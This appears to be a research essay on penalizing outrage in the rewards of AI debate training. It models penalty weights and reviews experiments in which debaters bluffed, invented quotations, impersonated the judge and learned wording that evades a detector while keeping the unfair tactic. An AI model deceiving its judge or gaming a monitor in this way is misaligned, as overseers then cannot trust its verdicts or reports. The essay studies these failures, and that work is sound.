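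Srinivasan compares apt anger to the appreciation of beauty. Someone can know that a practice is unjust without appreciating its injustice, just as they can know from a guidebook that a painting is beautiful without appreciating its beauty. Being angry is a way of appreciating injustice, which gives anger value even when it achieves nothing. Victims therefore often have to choose between responding fittingly to what was done to them and doing what would improve their situation. Srinivasan considers having to make this choice a further injustice, which she calls affective injustice.

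Her argument shows that a rule against anger imposes a burden, mostly on the people with the most to be angry about. Such a rule also lets the other side look reasonable without effort, because it is easy to stay calm about an injustice that happened to someone else. Her argument does not show that anger should always be expressed, since a reason to be angry can conflict with other reasons.

This argument applies poorly to AI debaters. A debater assigned to defend the neonatal unit has not lost a child, and it may be assigned to defend the flood wall next. Whether or not AI systems have feelings, a penalty doesn't force such a debater to choose between its dignity and its interests. The penalty would do people an affective injustice only if the debater spoke for them, for example by quoting flood victims whose anger the detector then penalized.

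The comparison with beauty applies better to debate. If anger helps a person take in how bad something is, an angry speech might help a judge do the same. A judge who reads that a hospital turned away 40 newborns may understand the sentence and still give the fact too little weight.

Psychologists have argued about the benefits of outrage too, though mainly its effects on groups. In *The Upside of Outrage* (2018), Victoria Spring, Daryl Cameron and Mina Cikara objected that researchers had concentrated on the harm outrage does. They pointed to studies of collective action, in which anger on behalf of a group motivates people to join protests and other efforts for change. William Brady, who led the work on the Digital Outrage Classifier, and Molly Crockett replied in *How Effective Is Online Outrage?* (2019) that these benefits might not extend to social media. Crockett had already argued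 that online platforms make outrage so easy to express that people might find it harder to tell the truly terrible from the merely disagreeable.

A debate judge does not need to join a protest, so a benefit to collective action is no reason to allow outrage in a debate. Crockett's point about how easy outrage is to express is more relevant, because it concerns what an audience can learn from outrage. When a mild-mannered neighbor is suddenly furious with the city, her fury is some evidence that the city has done something wrong, because she has little to gain from faking it and could lose her reputation for good sense.

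Outrage on social media can also carry this kind of information. *Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts* (2024) found that replies to misleading posts, both political and non-political, expressed more outrage after the platform displayed a correction written by other users. Some of this outrage was apparently a response to learning that the post was misleading, and a penalty on outrage would apply to those replies.

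Outrage from a debater trained to win is much weaker evidence of wrongdoing than a person's outrage. Training makes outrage more frequent wherever it helps the debater win, whether or not anyone has done wrong, and the debater would express it just as readily for either side if it worked equally well. The case for penalizing outrage is therefore stronger for AI debaters than for people. The best remaining defense of a debater's outrage is that it might help the judge give a true claim its proper weight.

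### Can the judge do without the anger?

The natural reply is that a debater can give the judge reasons without expressing outrage. A debater can report that the hospital turned away 40 newborns, explain why the city owed them care, and say that this was wrong, all in an even tone. If that is enough for a good verdict, the penalty on outrage does little harm. Proposals to rewrite speeches in calmer language before the judge reads them depend on the same assumption.

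An extreme case is a good test, because anger seems most fitting there. Let two debaters argue about whether an army should cut off food to a besieged city, with invented figures. The debater in favor says:

> Restricting supplies would end the siege about five months earlier. At current rates of loss, that would spare 9,000 of our soldiers.

Its opponent answers calmly:

> The plan works by starving civilians until the defenders give up. It would kill about 30,000 civilians, a third of them children. The laws of war prohibit starving civilians as a method of warfare.

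The opponent replies well here by exposing what "restricting supplies" means, correcting the one-sided count of deaths, and stating the rule the plan would break. Calling the plan monstrous probably wouldn't change the mind of a judge who still favored it, and a judge who was swayed by that would be unreliable on other questions.

But some detectors would still penalize this calm answer. A word list that flags "A flood could kill 25 people" would flag "kill" here too, and it might flag nothing in the speech for the siege. Although plain speech matters most on this question, a penalty based on counting words would reward the side proposing the atrocity for using euphemisms and penalize the side opposing it, which has to name what would happen.

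A calm tone might also subtly affect the judge. Tetlock found that people often accept a taboo tradeoff once someone presents it as routine. Two debaters calmly exchanging casualty estimates could make mass starvation look like an ordinary policy option. Nobody seems to have tested whether judges make this mistake in AI debates. If they do, showing anger could help correct it, and a debater who opposed the option without anger would have to tell the judge outright that it isn't ordinary.

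In the hardest version of the case, the opponent may want to say, "No army may do this, however many soldiers it would spare." This is unthinkability framing, but it also accurately describes the legal rule, which does not depend on how many soldiers would be lost in a siege. Speech C's claim that cost comparisons do not apply to newborns has the same form, but it is misleading because people would die without the flood wall too.

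A detector that responds to form would treat the two refusals alike. If it ignored both, it would fail to penalize Speech C, and if it flagged both, a debater would lose reward for correctly explaining why an atrocity is forbidden. To tell them apart, the detector would have to determine whether the option should be ruled out, which is a large part of what the judge was supposed to decide.

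## How would the penalty enter a debater's reward?

A developer who has chosen a detector and is willing to live with its mistakes can subtract its score from the debater's reward:

R = w − λs

Here w is the share of the judge's votes that the debater wins, and s is the detector's score for its speech, from 0 to 1. The penalty weight λ sets how much one unit of score reduces the reward. If λ is 0, the reward depends only on the votes. If λ is 1, a speech with the highest possible score gets zero reward even if it wins every vote.

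With a single verdict, w could only be 0 or 1. Kenton and colleagues got a finer measure by running their AI judge eight times on each debate. A debater that won six of the eight votes received 0.75, and its opponent received 0.25.

Kenton and colleagues' method trains the model by comparing versions of the same speech. A program plays a debate up to a randomly chosen turn, has the model write several versions of the next speech, and plays each one through to a verdict. It then makes the versions with higher rewards more likely. The penalty therefore affects training only when it differs between versions. If the topic alone raises every version's score by the same amount, the extra deduction cancels out.

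Asking debaters to stay calm would be simpler than changing their reward, but training can override such requests. Kenton and colleagues prompted one critic to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, and another to present the strongest evidence against every solution. Both learned to object and nitpick, because both earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution. Prompts matter more when a developer uses debaters without training them. Carro and colleagues, for example, told their debaters to use "both logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric," and a developer could leave out the request for rhetoric.

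### When outrage stops paying

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a calm version of a speech wins 50% of the votes and gets a detector score of 0.10, while an outraged version wins 58% and gets 0.70. The 8-point gain in votes is close to the 8.6-point shift that Liu and colleagues measured for rhetorical tactics other than outrage.

Outrage then adds 0.08 in votes to the debater's reward and subtracts an extra 0.60 × λ in penalty. It lowers the total reward once λ exceeds 0.08 / 0.60, or about 0.13.

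| Penalty weight (λ) | Reward for the calm version | Reward for the outraged version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 0.133 | 0.487 | 0.487 |
| 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Now suppose a debater calmly reports that the hospital counted the same newborns twice, and the detector wrongly gives this speech 0.40 instead of 0.10. At the break-even weight, the mistake lowers the debater's reward by 0.30 × 0.133, or about 0.04, which is half of what the debater would have gained from outrage. If leaving out the accusation would bring the score back to 0.10, training favors leaving it out unless the accusation wins the debater at least 4 more votes in 100.

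Lowering λ would reduce the reward a debater loses to a scoring error, but outrage would then raise a debater's net reward again. At the break-even weight, that loss as a fraction of the gain from outrage always equals the error in the score divided by the true gap between outraged and calm speeches, here 0.30 / 0.60. Only a detector that separates the two kinds of speech better can lower that fraction.

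The developer also has to guess how much a debater gains from outrage. Liu and colleagues' 95% interval runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points, which would put the break-even weight between about 0.05 and 0.24. If a cautious developer chose 0.24, the same mistake would lower the debater's reward by about 0.07. That is more than twice what the debater could gain from outrage if the true gain were only 2.9 points.

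A single weight also has to work for every topic. On a factual question where outrage loses votes anyway, the penalty has little to prevent, but its mistakes still reduce the debater's reward. On a taboo tradeoff, outrage might raise a debater's share from 50% to 80%. The weight would then have to exceed 0.50, and the same mistake would reduce the reward by 0.15.

A developer could measure the gain by giving the outraged wording to each side in turn. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) takes a similar precaution when it compares debaters. Because some answers are easier to defend, it has both debaters argue each side and averages their win rates. Setting λ from an average, however, could make the penalty too small for one side. If outrage gains 14 points for the neonatal unit and 2 for the flood wall, the unit's side would still benefit from outrage under a weight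 based on the average of 8.

A small penalty weight may be enough when calm and outraged speeches win about equally often. In Holland and colleagues' theoretical work, a debater usually has many ways to win and can choose among them to serve a second aim. Their reward formula adds this aim, also weighted by λ, to the reward for winning. They worry that debaters will use this freedom to pursue hidden aims, but a developer could use it to favor calm speeches while losing almost no votes.

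### Per word or per speech?

A developer who switches detectors has to set λ again, because the right weight depends on what the detector measures. A word list gives the share of flagged words, while a classifier or a prompted model usually gives one score for the whole speech. In Speech B, the outraged speech from the city's debate, only 6.7% of the words were flagged. To cancel a gain of 0.08, λ would have to be about 1.2, nine times the weight in the example above.

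If the penalty depends on the share of words that are flagged, a debater can reduce it by padding the speech. Using the number of flagged words instead penalizes longer speeches more. Both methods rank speeches of equal length identically, so a developer who uses a word list has a good reason to set a fixed speech length first.

If the program scores the whole speech at once, one vicious sentence among 300 calm words might barely raise the score, although the judge may well remember it. The program could instead score each sentence and use the highest result, but this gives the detector many more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags 5% of calm sentences, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one sentence in 54% of calm fifteen-sentence speeches.

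### A threshold or a sliding scale?

Under the formula R = w − λs, any increase in the score lowers the reward, including increases caused by the detector's errors. A threshold would instead deduct a fixed amount from the reward for any speech that scores above, say, 0.50. An allowance would deduct nothing up to a certain score, then deduct in proportion to the excess. Kenton and colleagues' word limit worked this way.

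The table applies all three to the same example, in which outrage gains 0.08 and raises the score from 0.10 to 0.70. The last two columns show how much a calm speech that should have scored 0.10 loses when it is scored wrongly.

| Penalty | Weight or deduction at which outrage breaks even | Cost if the detector gives 0.40 | Cost if the detector gives 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding scale | 0.133 per unit of score | 0.04 | 0.07 |
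| Threshold at 0.50 | 0.08 per flagged speech | 0 | 0.08 |
| Allowance up to 0.40 | 0.267 per unit above 0.40 | 0 | 0.05 |

The allowance works best here, but that depends on where the cutoff is set. Unlike the sliding scale, the threshold and the allowance both ignore small errors, but they also leave speeches just below the cutoff unpenalized. Under the threshold, a speech that scores 0.49 receives no penalty, so training would favor it over a calmer speech if it wins more votes.

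*AutoRule* (2025) defends yes-or-no scoring. It uses a language model to check a response against a list of rules, and the share of rules satisfied becomes part of the reward. The paper argues that a model makes fewer mistakes for training to exploit when it only has to decide whether a response satisfies a rule. That is plausible for blatant outrage, but in a borderline speech, a slight difference in wording can trigger the full deduction.

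Tiny differences can matter on a sliding scale too. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) is about unlearning, or training a model to stop producing certain information. One of its rewards uses a classifier's score rounded to two decimal places. The training algorithm, GRPO, trains the model on differences in reward among several answers to the same prompt, so without rounding, meaningless fluctuations in the classifier's score could affect what the model learns. A developer could round an outrage score for the same reason, although rounding wouldn't fix a larger error, such as a speech getting 0.40 instead of 0.10.

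The simplest reward in that paper gives 1 to a text that contains none of the forbidden patterns and 0 to a text that contains any. This makes sense when the model should never mention something. It would work badly in a debate, where a debater who opposes starving a besieged city would lose its entire reward for using the word "kill."

### Should one debater's penalty be the other's gain?

In an ordinary debate, the two debaters' shares of the vote add up to 1, so either can gain only at the other's expense. If each debater pays its own penalty, the rewards add up to 1 − λ(s_A + s_B), and both debaters can do better at once by calming down. This is what the developer wants. But the conflict between the debaters also gives each one a reason to expose the other's errors, and a developer might prefer to keep it intact. The constant-sum version does this by charging each debater only for the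 difference between the two scores:

R_A = w_A − λ(s_A − s_B)

R_B = w_B − λ(s_B − s_A)

These rewards always add up to 1, but debater A now earns λ for every unit of B's score. With λ at 0.133, raising B's score from 0.10 to 0.70 adds 0.08 to A's reward, the same amount that outrage gained in votes. A debater could earn this by making a false accusation that provokes an angry reply, or by using a euphemism that its opponent has to correct in blunter words. In the siege debate, the side in favor could talk about "restricting supplies" and be rewarded when its opponent mentions starving and killing civilians.

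A debater can provoke an opponent only if the opponent has yet to speak. When both debaters write at the same time, as in the opening speeches of Arnesen and colleagues' debates, neither can affect the other's wording in that round.

When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, the critic began to bluff, inventing quotations and falsely claiming that its opponent had misread the problem. In debates that allowed a reply, the opponent answered with capital letters, bold type and accusations against the critic. The bluffs may have provoked this tone, or the tone may simply have won votes. The experiment was not designed to distinguish these explanations.

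A debater could also be penalized for quoting its opponent's outrage. Suppose the debater for the flood wall answers Speech B with "Calling my position 'shameful' and saying that it 'disgusts' you is no answer to the flood figures." Two of these 17 words are on the word list used earlier to score the three speeches by hand, so the reply's flagged share is about 12%, compared with 6.7% for Speech B. The debater would receive a higher penalty for objecting to the outrage than its opponent received for expressing it. Under the constant-sum version, the opponent would also be rewarded for being quoted.

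A program could fix part of this problem by removing exact quotations of earlier speeches before scoring. It would still leave in paraphrases of those speeches and quotations used as evidence, such as a flood victim's words.

The simple version, in which each debater is penalized only for its own speech, therefore looks safer. Kenton and colleagues appear to have done the same with their word limit, penalizing the debater that exceeded it without rewarding its opponent, and their training stayed stable.

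### The closest precedent: a penalty on length

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment with three participants that is the closest thing to a test of this kind of penalty.

- **Alice**, the generator, solved a competition-style mathematics problem and explained the solution.
- **Bob**, the critic, read the solution and argued against it. Alice and Bob were the same model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with different prompts.
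- **The judge** was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. It decided whether Alice's final answer was correct. On its own, it solved about two-thirds of the problems.

The researchers knew the right answers but hid them from the judge, so they could measure when a debater was winning without being right.

Bob won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for length before the researchers limited his critiques. Alice's accuracy collapsed in these preliminary runs, according to Kenton and colleagues' summary of the work. A generator learns little from the verdicts if it loses whatever it writes.

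The researchers then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words on critiques and replies. They stated the limit in the prompt and reduced the debater's reward in proportion to the number of words above it. Alice's original solution and each debater's private reasoning before speaking had no limit.

With the limits in place, the judge's verdicts correlated with the truth about as strongly as before for much of training. In a comparison without Bob, where Alice only had to convince the judge, the verdicts steadily became less reliable, and Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or her absent opponent.

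The effect on Alice's accuracy was smaller.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Alice and the judge, without Bob | 72.6% |
| Debate with a word limit | 74.7% |
| Reward based on the correct answers | 77.3% |

Training on the correct answers shows roughly how well the model could have done. Debate closed 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the other two methods, which is the 45% recovery that Kenton and colleagues report. They consider the judge's stability more important, since a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

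The 45% measures the benefit of adding a critic with a word limit, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the limit. The evidence for the limit itself comes from comparing these results with the preliminary runs, which the researchers report in less detail. All three limits led to similar accuracy, so the exact number of words doesn't seem to have mattered much. A penalty on outrage might also work about equally well across a range of λ values, but nobody has tested this.

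The researchers acknowledge that the limit reduced clarity. They worry that the judge might miss real flaws when Bob can't fully explain a subtle error, and they call for ways to keep the game balanced while restricting the critic less.

The 150-word limit also didn't stop Bob from looking for other ways to influence the judge. He became more aggressive, used bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the debate. He wrote in capitals and insisted that the judge had to reject solutions because of some catastrophic flaw. This happened in debates about mathematics, with a judge that had been instructed to ignore persuasive language. It is probably the best available sign that debate training can produce heated language without anyone asking for it.

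According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker AI judge in a concurrent experiment, but had more trouble with their critic. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections, more so as training went on. Kenton and colleagues point out that the two results are hard to compare directly because the other team's model could already solve most of its problems before training.

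Whether such behavior matters depends on what the developer wants from the debate. The DeepMind team plans to keep only Alice's first answer and discard the rest, so it accepts that Bob may lie as long as Alice's answers improve. For this purpose, penalizing Bob's outrage is worthwhile only if it misleads the judge often enough to affect what Alice learns. The penalty matters more when people read the whole debate to decide something like the city's budget.

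### Why length is easier to penalize than outrage

A program can count words exactly, whatever the topic. If Bob writes 120 words when the limit is 100, he is 20 over. An outrage score, by contrast, is an estimate, and even trained readers often disagree about what it should be. When outrage is rare, most of the speeches a detector flags may contain none.

Exact counting also means that a debater can avoid a length penalty only by writing less, which directly reduces the length that the judge was overvaluing. But a debater can lower its outrage score either by expressing less outrage or by finding wording that the detector scores too low, and training favors whichever loses fewer votes. The more a debater trains against one fixed detector, the more of the detector's mistakes it is likely to find.

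A word limit is also fairer to the two sides. A hundred-word limit gives the case for the neonatal unit and the case for the flood wall equal space, although one may need more explanation than the other. A limit on outrage restricts whichever side has more to condemn, such as the side opposing starvation in the siege debate.

Even so, the word limit removed some useful content. An outrage penalty would probably do the same, and the detector's mistakes would do further harm.

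Capital letters, bold type and exclamation marks are as easy to measure as length, and they almost never contribute to an argument. A developer could penalize them by exact count, or strip them out before the judge reads the speech, and use the detector only for what remains.

### Has anyone tried it?

No published experiment seems to have trained debaters with a penalty on moral or outraged language. The closest attempt to penalize tone was in OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), which aimed to make a chatbot refuse harmful requests without lecturing the user. One feature it scored was "judgmental" language, which criticizes the request or the user's values, as in "That request is reprehensible."

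Their method resembles the formula R = w − λs, but with about 20 features instead of one. For each feature, a language model answers a yes-or-no question about the chatbot's reply, and the feature's value is the probability the model gives to "yes". The total reward is the usual helpfulness score plus a weighted sum of these features.

The researchers generated sets of replies that ranged from ideal to unacceptable and fitted the weights so that better replies received higher rewards. A developer could rank sample debate speeches and fit λ to that ranking. A truthful accusation in strong words might rank below the same accusation in calm words, but above a speech that omits it. If no value of λ reproduced the ranking, the developer would learn before training that the detector was unsuitable.

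Mu and colleagues illustrate a similar ordering with a seven-point scale for refusals. Judgmental language lowers a reply's score by one point, while providing the forbidden content gives it the lowest score, so tone counts, but much less than substance.

Averaged over all the features, the smallest grading model answered 44% of the questions correctly and the largest answered 94%. The finished chatbot scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human feedback. This measure doesn't isolate tone, so it can't show how much the penalty on judgmental language contributed.

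The result is some evidence that a developer can write such a penalty and train with it. It is weaker evidence about debate, because a chatbot that refuses a request rarely needs moral criticism and gains nothing by adding it. A debater may need moral words to make its case, and it may also win votes by overusing them. Training would therefore reward the debater for finding wording that sways the judge and gets past the detector, which would put the detector under more pressure than the chatbot's grader faced.

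## Would debaters learn to say the same thing in neutral words?

Debaters probably would on questions where judges accept that some things should not be compared, though nobody seems to have tested this by training debaters with a penalty for moralized or outrage language. They would likely stop calling it shameful to put a price on babies, as in speech B, and calmly explain that cost comparisons do not apply, as in speech C.

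1. Judges give votes to a debater who presents the other option as unthinkable, whether or not the debater sounds angry.
2. The penalty lowers the reward only for wording that the detector picks up.
3. Training makes a kind of speech more common if it keeps the votes and gets a lower score.

Even a perfect outrage detector would give Speech C a low score. A developer could raise the penalty weight until even low scores led to a significant penalty, but honest speeches would then lose far more reward whenever the detector misjudged them.

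### The price of deterring Speech C

The reward formula is R = w − λs. In the invented figures used earlier, a calm comparison of the two projects wins 50% of the votes and scores 0.10, and an outraged speech wins 58% and scores 0.70. We can add a calm refusal to compare, like Speech C, that wins 56% and scores 0.15.

| Penalty weight (λ) | Calm comparison | Outraged speech | Calm refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
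| 0 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| 1.20 | 0.38 | −0.26 | 0.38 |

Without a penalty, outrage gets the highest reward. The calm refusal gets the highest reward when the penalty weight λ is between about 0.04 and 1.2. Above 1.2, the calm comparison overtakes it, because the refusal gets only 0.06 more in votes and its penalized score is 0.05 higher, which gives a break-even weight of 0.06 / 0.05 = 1.2.

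This is nine times the weight that made outrage a net disadvantage. Suppose again that a debater calmly reports that the hospital counted the same newborns twice, and the detector gives the speech 0.40 instead of 0.10. At a weight of 1.2, the mistake lowers the debater's reward by 0.30 × 1.2, or 0.36. If leaving out the accusation would avoid that loss, the accusation would have to win 36 more votes in 100 to be worth making.

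With a moderate weight, such as 0.20, debaters would keep three-quarters of the advantage that the penalty was supposed to remove. As they moved from outrage to calm refusal, their share of the votes would fall only from 58% to 56%. A developer would still find the scores encouraging, because the average would fall from 0.70 to 0.15, close to the 0.10 of an ordinary calm speech.

These results depend heavily on the calm refusal winning 56% of the votes. If it won only 51%, a weight of 0.20 would be enough to deter it, and if it won 50% or less, no penalty would be needed.

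The developer could also switch to a moralization detector that scored Speech C at 0.40, which would lower the break-even weight to 0.20. But a debater who calmly argued that solitary confinement is cruel might also score 0.40 and lose 0.06 for an argument the judge ought to hear.

### Does refusing to compare win votes without anger?

Politicians often make the kind of appeal found in Speech C. Political scientists call it sacred rhetoric, and it rests on beliefs the speaker treats as indisputable instead of on reasoning about consequences. In *The Absolutist Advantage*, Marietta (2009) analyzed American presidential debates from 1976 to 2004 and found that Republican candidates relied on it more heavily than their opponents and that it often gave them an "absolutist advantage."

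A speaker can fit this description without using emotional words. A candidate can say in a flat voice that a right must be upheld whatever it costs. The debater in Speech C does much the same by treating the city's duty to newborns as settled and declining to discuss other uses for the money.

Still, Marietta's finding only weakly supports the 56%. Looking principled may help presidential candidates with voters who never compare the policies, but a debate judge has to choose between two answers to one question. A candidate who invokes a sacred belief can also be angry about it, so the advantage doesn't show how much a calm refusal would help by itself.

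Tetlock and colleagues' hospital experiment is more direct evidence that anger isn't needed, because Robert's long deliberation alone made readers more outraged. If a judge reacts to comparisons this way, a debater may only have to point out that the opponent is making one.

Some evidence also suggests that calm wording would lose votes. In the parliamentary arguments Chen and Eger studied, emotion made an argument more convincing more often than it made it less convincing. Research on online comments is mixed. Rossini's *Beyond Incivility* cites work by Chen and Ng in which people saw civil comments as more persuasive than uncivil ones, but also work by Mutz suggesting that incivility helps people notice and remember arguments. Being remembered probably matters more to someone posting among hundreds of strangers than to a debater whose judge reads the whole transcript.

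None of these researchers compared an angry refusal to weigh two options with a calm one. The calm version could keep nearly all of the votes or almost none, and the effect may vary by question. If people readily see the choice as a taboo tradeoff, the judge might become indignant even when the debater stays calm. But in a dispute about road maintenance, a debater who calmly announced that costs were irrelevant would probably sound evasive.

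### What happens when parliaments ban words

Parliaments have long forbidden certain expressions in debate, and their members have found substitutes. TheyWorkForYou's *Unparliamentary Language* lists "coward," "rat" and "traitor" among the words to which Speakers of the British House of Commons have objected. Members also may not accuse each other of lying. Winston Churchill's phrase "terminological inexactitude" is the most famous way around that rule.

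Churchill's phrase "terminological inexactitude" is still in use. After Australia's Speaker banned "lie," a columnist in The Spectator Australia's *Aussie Life* (2026) suggested that the opposition use the phrase against the prime minister instead. The columnist questioned the usual story that Churchill meant it as a joking substitute for "lie," but listeners now understand it that way.

*Use of unparliamentary language*, written evidence from 2012 by Robert Rogers, then Clerk of the House of Commons and its senior official, gives a plainer example. In 1984 the MP Tam Dalyell asked, "Is it the submarine commander or the Prime Minister who is lying?" The Speaker told him not to use that word, so Dalyell asked which of the two was telling the truth. Both questions imply that one of the two was lying, but a program that counted accusing words would flag only the first question.

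Neutral substitutes are available because some words acquire an emotional charge that their near-synonyms lack, as The New World's *Parliamentary fibs and fables* explains. "Economical with the truth" can mean much the same as "lying" without sounding as harsh. A penalty on moral-emotional language would make debaters look for such substitutes.

Adding the substitutes to the list doesn't end the problem. TIME's *Foreign News Bad Words* reports that the fifteenth edition of Erskine May, the standard guide to British parliamentary procedure, listed four more expressions barred since the war, including "stool pigeons" and "cheat." In New Zealand, according to NZHistory's *Unparliamentary words*, some members got their meaning across without attracting the Speaker's attention, and parliament had a reference list of unparliamentary language by the 1930s.

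Members of New Zealand's parliament kept inventing new insults. The indexes of its debates record "hypnotised rabbits" in 1949 and "energy of a tired snail returning home from a funeral" in 1963. A 1957 entry, "kind of animal that gnaws holes," looks like a way of calling someone a rat. Most of these words are harmless on their own, so a developer who added them to a word list would mainly penalize debaters for mentioning animals.

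The British rules now rely on context rather than a fixed list of forbidden words. Rogers advised against bringing back a list, because it would ignore context and some members might find it an irresistible temptation.

The comparison with AI debate is limited because a parliament bans insults mainly to keep its members courteous. If Dalyell repeats his accusation politely, the ban has mostly worked. The penalty in AI debate is meant to change how the judge decides, so it would fail if a debater still refused to compare but did so politely.

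The same skill at rewording can also help honest debaters. A debater who calls the hospital's double counting disgraceful could say instead that the hospital counted some newborns twice and should have known better. The judge would still hear the accusation, so the penalty would do less harm. The more easily debaters can restate accusations calmly, the less a developer has to worry about losing true ones, and the more about refusals like Speech C.

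Some parliamentary euphemisms also work only if listeners know which word the speaker is avoiding, as with "terminological inexactitude" for "lie". An AI judge that has never encountered a debater's euphemism might miss its meaning, and the debater would then gain nothing from using it. Speech C doesn't have this problem because its refusal is explicit.

### Hostile content in a civil tone

Rossini studied the difference between tone and content in political comments from Brazil. She defines incivility as features of tone, such as vulgar words or name-calling, that someone could remove without changing the substance of the comment. Intolerance is a matter of substance and includes discrimination, threats, and attempts to deny people their rights. One of her examples, the view that people on welfare should not be allowed to vote, contains no rude words.

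Two people coded 12,330 comments on 157 news stories from a large Brazilian portal. Some comments came from Facebook and others from the news sites. They coded incivility and intolerance separately, so a comment could have both, one or neither. Rossini's percentages imply roughly these numbers for every 1,000 comments.

| | Intolerant | Not intolerant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncivil | 41 | 337 | 378 |
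| Civil | 37 | 585 | 622 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

A moderator who used a perfect detector of incivility to find intolerant comments would miss 48% of them, and only about 11% of the comments it flagged would be intolerant. Its F1 for intolerance would be about 0.18. Uncivil comments were intolerant more often than civil ones, at about 11% compared with 6%, but incivility is still not a good substitute for reading what a comment proposes.

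Removing the rude comments would also have removed a lot of reasoning. After adjusting for topic and platform, Rossini found that comments justifying an opinion had about 61% higher odds of being uncivil, though she did not judge how good the reasons were. Intolerant comments, by contrast, were less likely than others to include any reasons. She concludes that moderators of online discussions should focus on substance instead of tone.

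The civil but intolerant comments show that people can express hostile content politely without being trained to. More people might have done so if their tone had been penalized. But intolerance differs from unthinkability framing, which excludes options rather than people. Rossini's figures support the claim that a penalty on tone can miss the content, but she did not test how the comments affected readers, so the figures don't show whether the polite versions persuade.

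Detectors that look for moralization instead of tone have mainly a different weakness, which is implicit demands. In Becker and colleagues' test, most of the moralizing passages that models missed made their demand only implicitly. A debater could therefore go further than Speech C and write, "The neonatal unit is a baseline commitment. The flood wall is a discretionary item." These sentences sound like budget terminology, but a judge who accepts the two labels has nothing left to compare.

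### Would training find the calm version?

Even if calm refusals win votes and get low scores, a debater can learn to use them only if it sometimes writes one. For example, Kenton and colleagues' method can favor only versions of a speech that the model has produced.

Suppose the model writes eight versions at a penalty weight of 0.20, and each earns the average reward for its type from the earlier table. Three are outraged (0.44 each), four are calm, honest comparisons (0.48 each), and one is a calm refusal (0.53). The average reward is about 0.47, so the refusal is 0.06 above average, the comparisons are 0.01 above, and the outraged versions are 0.03 below. Training would then push hardest toward the calm refusal, even though only one of the eight versions was a refusal. If the model had written no refusals, training would have favored the honest comparisons.

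Real rewards would be much noisier than this. If each debate had eight votes and a speech had an independent 50% chance of winning each one, luck alone would typically move its share of the votes by about 18 percentage points. The model would have to write about 100 speeches of each kind before the 0.05 gap between calm refusals and calm comparisons was twice its standard error.

The penalty on outrage would give a clearer signal, because it separates outraged speeches from calm comparisons by 0.12 at this weight and a detector usually gives the same speech the same score. Debaters would probably drop the angry words early in training and learn only later which calm speeches win. A developer who tested them just after the outrage disappeared might find honest comparisons and stop worrying too soon.

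Debaters learning to say the same thing in neutral words would be an example of over-optimization, in which training keeps raising the score on an imperfect measure after it has stopped improving what the developer cares about. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they optimized a language model against the smaller models, the scores from those models kept rising, while the score from the large one rose at first and then fell.

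A debater's reward combines the judge's votes, an imperfect measure of the argument's quality, with the detector's score, an imperfect measure of an unfair way of winning. Calm refusals could improve this reward without improving the judge's decisions, which could even get worse if debaters became more skilled at refusing.

Under the word limit, Kenton and colleagues' critic turned to bold type and aggressive language, possibly in place of another tactic. But it might have developed the same habits without the limit.

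Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that penalizing a monitor's alarms during training also led models to evade the monitor. But in some of their experiments with medical chats and short biographies, better-designed interventions returned the unwanted behavior to its level before training. So penalties can work, and debaters may not always replace a penalized tactic.

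### Can an opponent answer a calm refusal?

Speech C may be easier to answer than Speech B because the debater openly states a rule against cost comparisons, which the opponent can test. The opponent can point out that floods kill people too, including newborns, so the city has the same duty under either option. That gives the judge something specific to decide. Speech B contains the same rule, but the opponent has to extract it from an insult and answer without sounding defensive.

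If this reply cut the calm refusal's vote share from 56% to 51%, a penalty weight of 0.20 would be enough to deter it. Because the two debaters are usually copies of one model, the model would also practice answering calm refusals as it learned to make them. This is the best reason to hope the shift to calm words would be an improvement, even if the refusals continued.

No experiment seems to have measured whether opponents answer calm refusals more successfully than angry ones. Rossini's study doesn't settle the question either. She argues that intolerance tends to go unchallenged because it appears in discussions where people agree, but the relationship between intolerance and disagreement was not statistically significant in her model.

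The reply is also harder to make when the refusal is less explicit. To answer the sentences about a baseline commitment and a discretionary item, the opponent must first explain that these labels assume the conclusion. That explanation takes up words and may look to a judge like a quibble about terminology. A debater facing both the penalty and a capable opponent would therefore have a reason to imply refusals instead of stating them.

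### When would a debater simply drop the tactic?

A debater might also find that facts are more persuasive, as they were in the political conversations Hackenburg and colleagues studied, and stop refusing to compare. If a speech full of relevant facts won 57% of the votes and scored 0.10, it would earn more than a calm refusal at any penalty weight.

Parliamentary records can't show how often members drop an insult instead of rewording it, because they contain only the reworded ones. Rogers does mention a reason for restraint, having seen members' language do more damage to their own reputations than to their targets. If a judge reacted the same way, a debater would lose votes for outrage and might give it up without learning a substitute.

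Whether a debater does better by using facts depends on which side it has to defend. The figures in Speech A favor the neonatal unit, so a debater defending the unit has little reason to avoid comparing it with the flood wall. Suppose instead that the flood wall would save more lives, and that the unit's side would win 35% of the votes by comparing honestly but 45% by calmly refusing to. If the scores are still 0.10 for the honest comparison and 0.15 for the refusal, the penalty weight would have to exceed 2 to deter the refusal. Debaters would therefore have the most reason to refuse calmly when a fair comparison would hurt their case most, and a penalty on outrage would do little to stop them.

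## What could replace or supplement the penalty, and how could it be tested?

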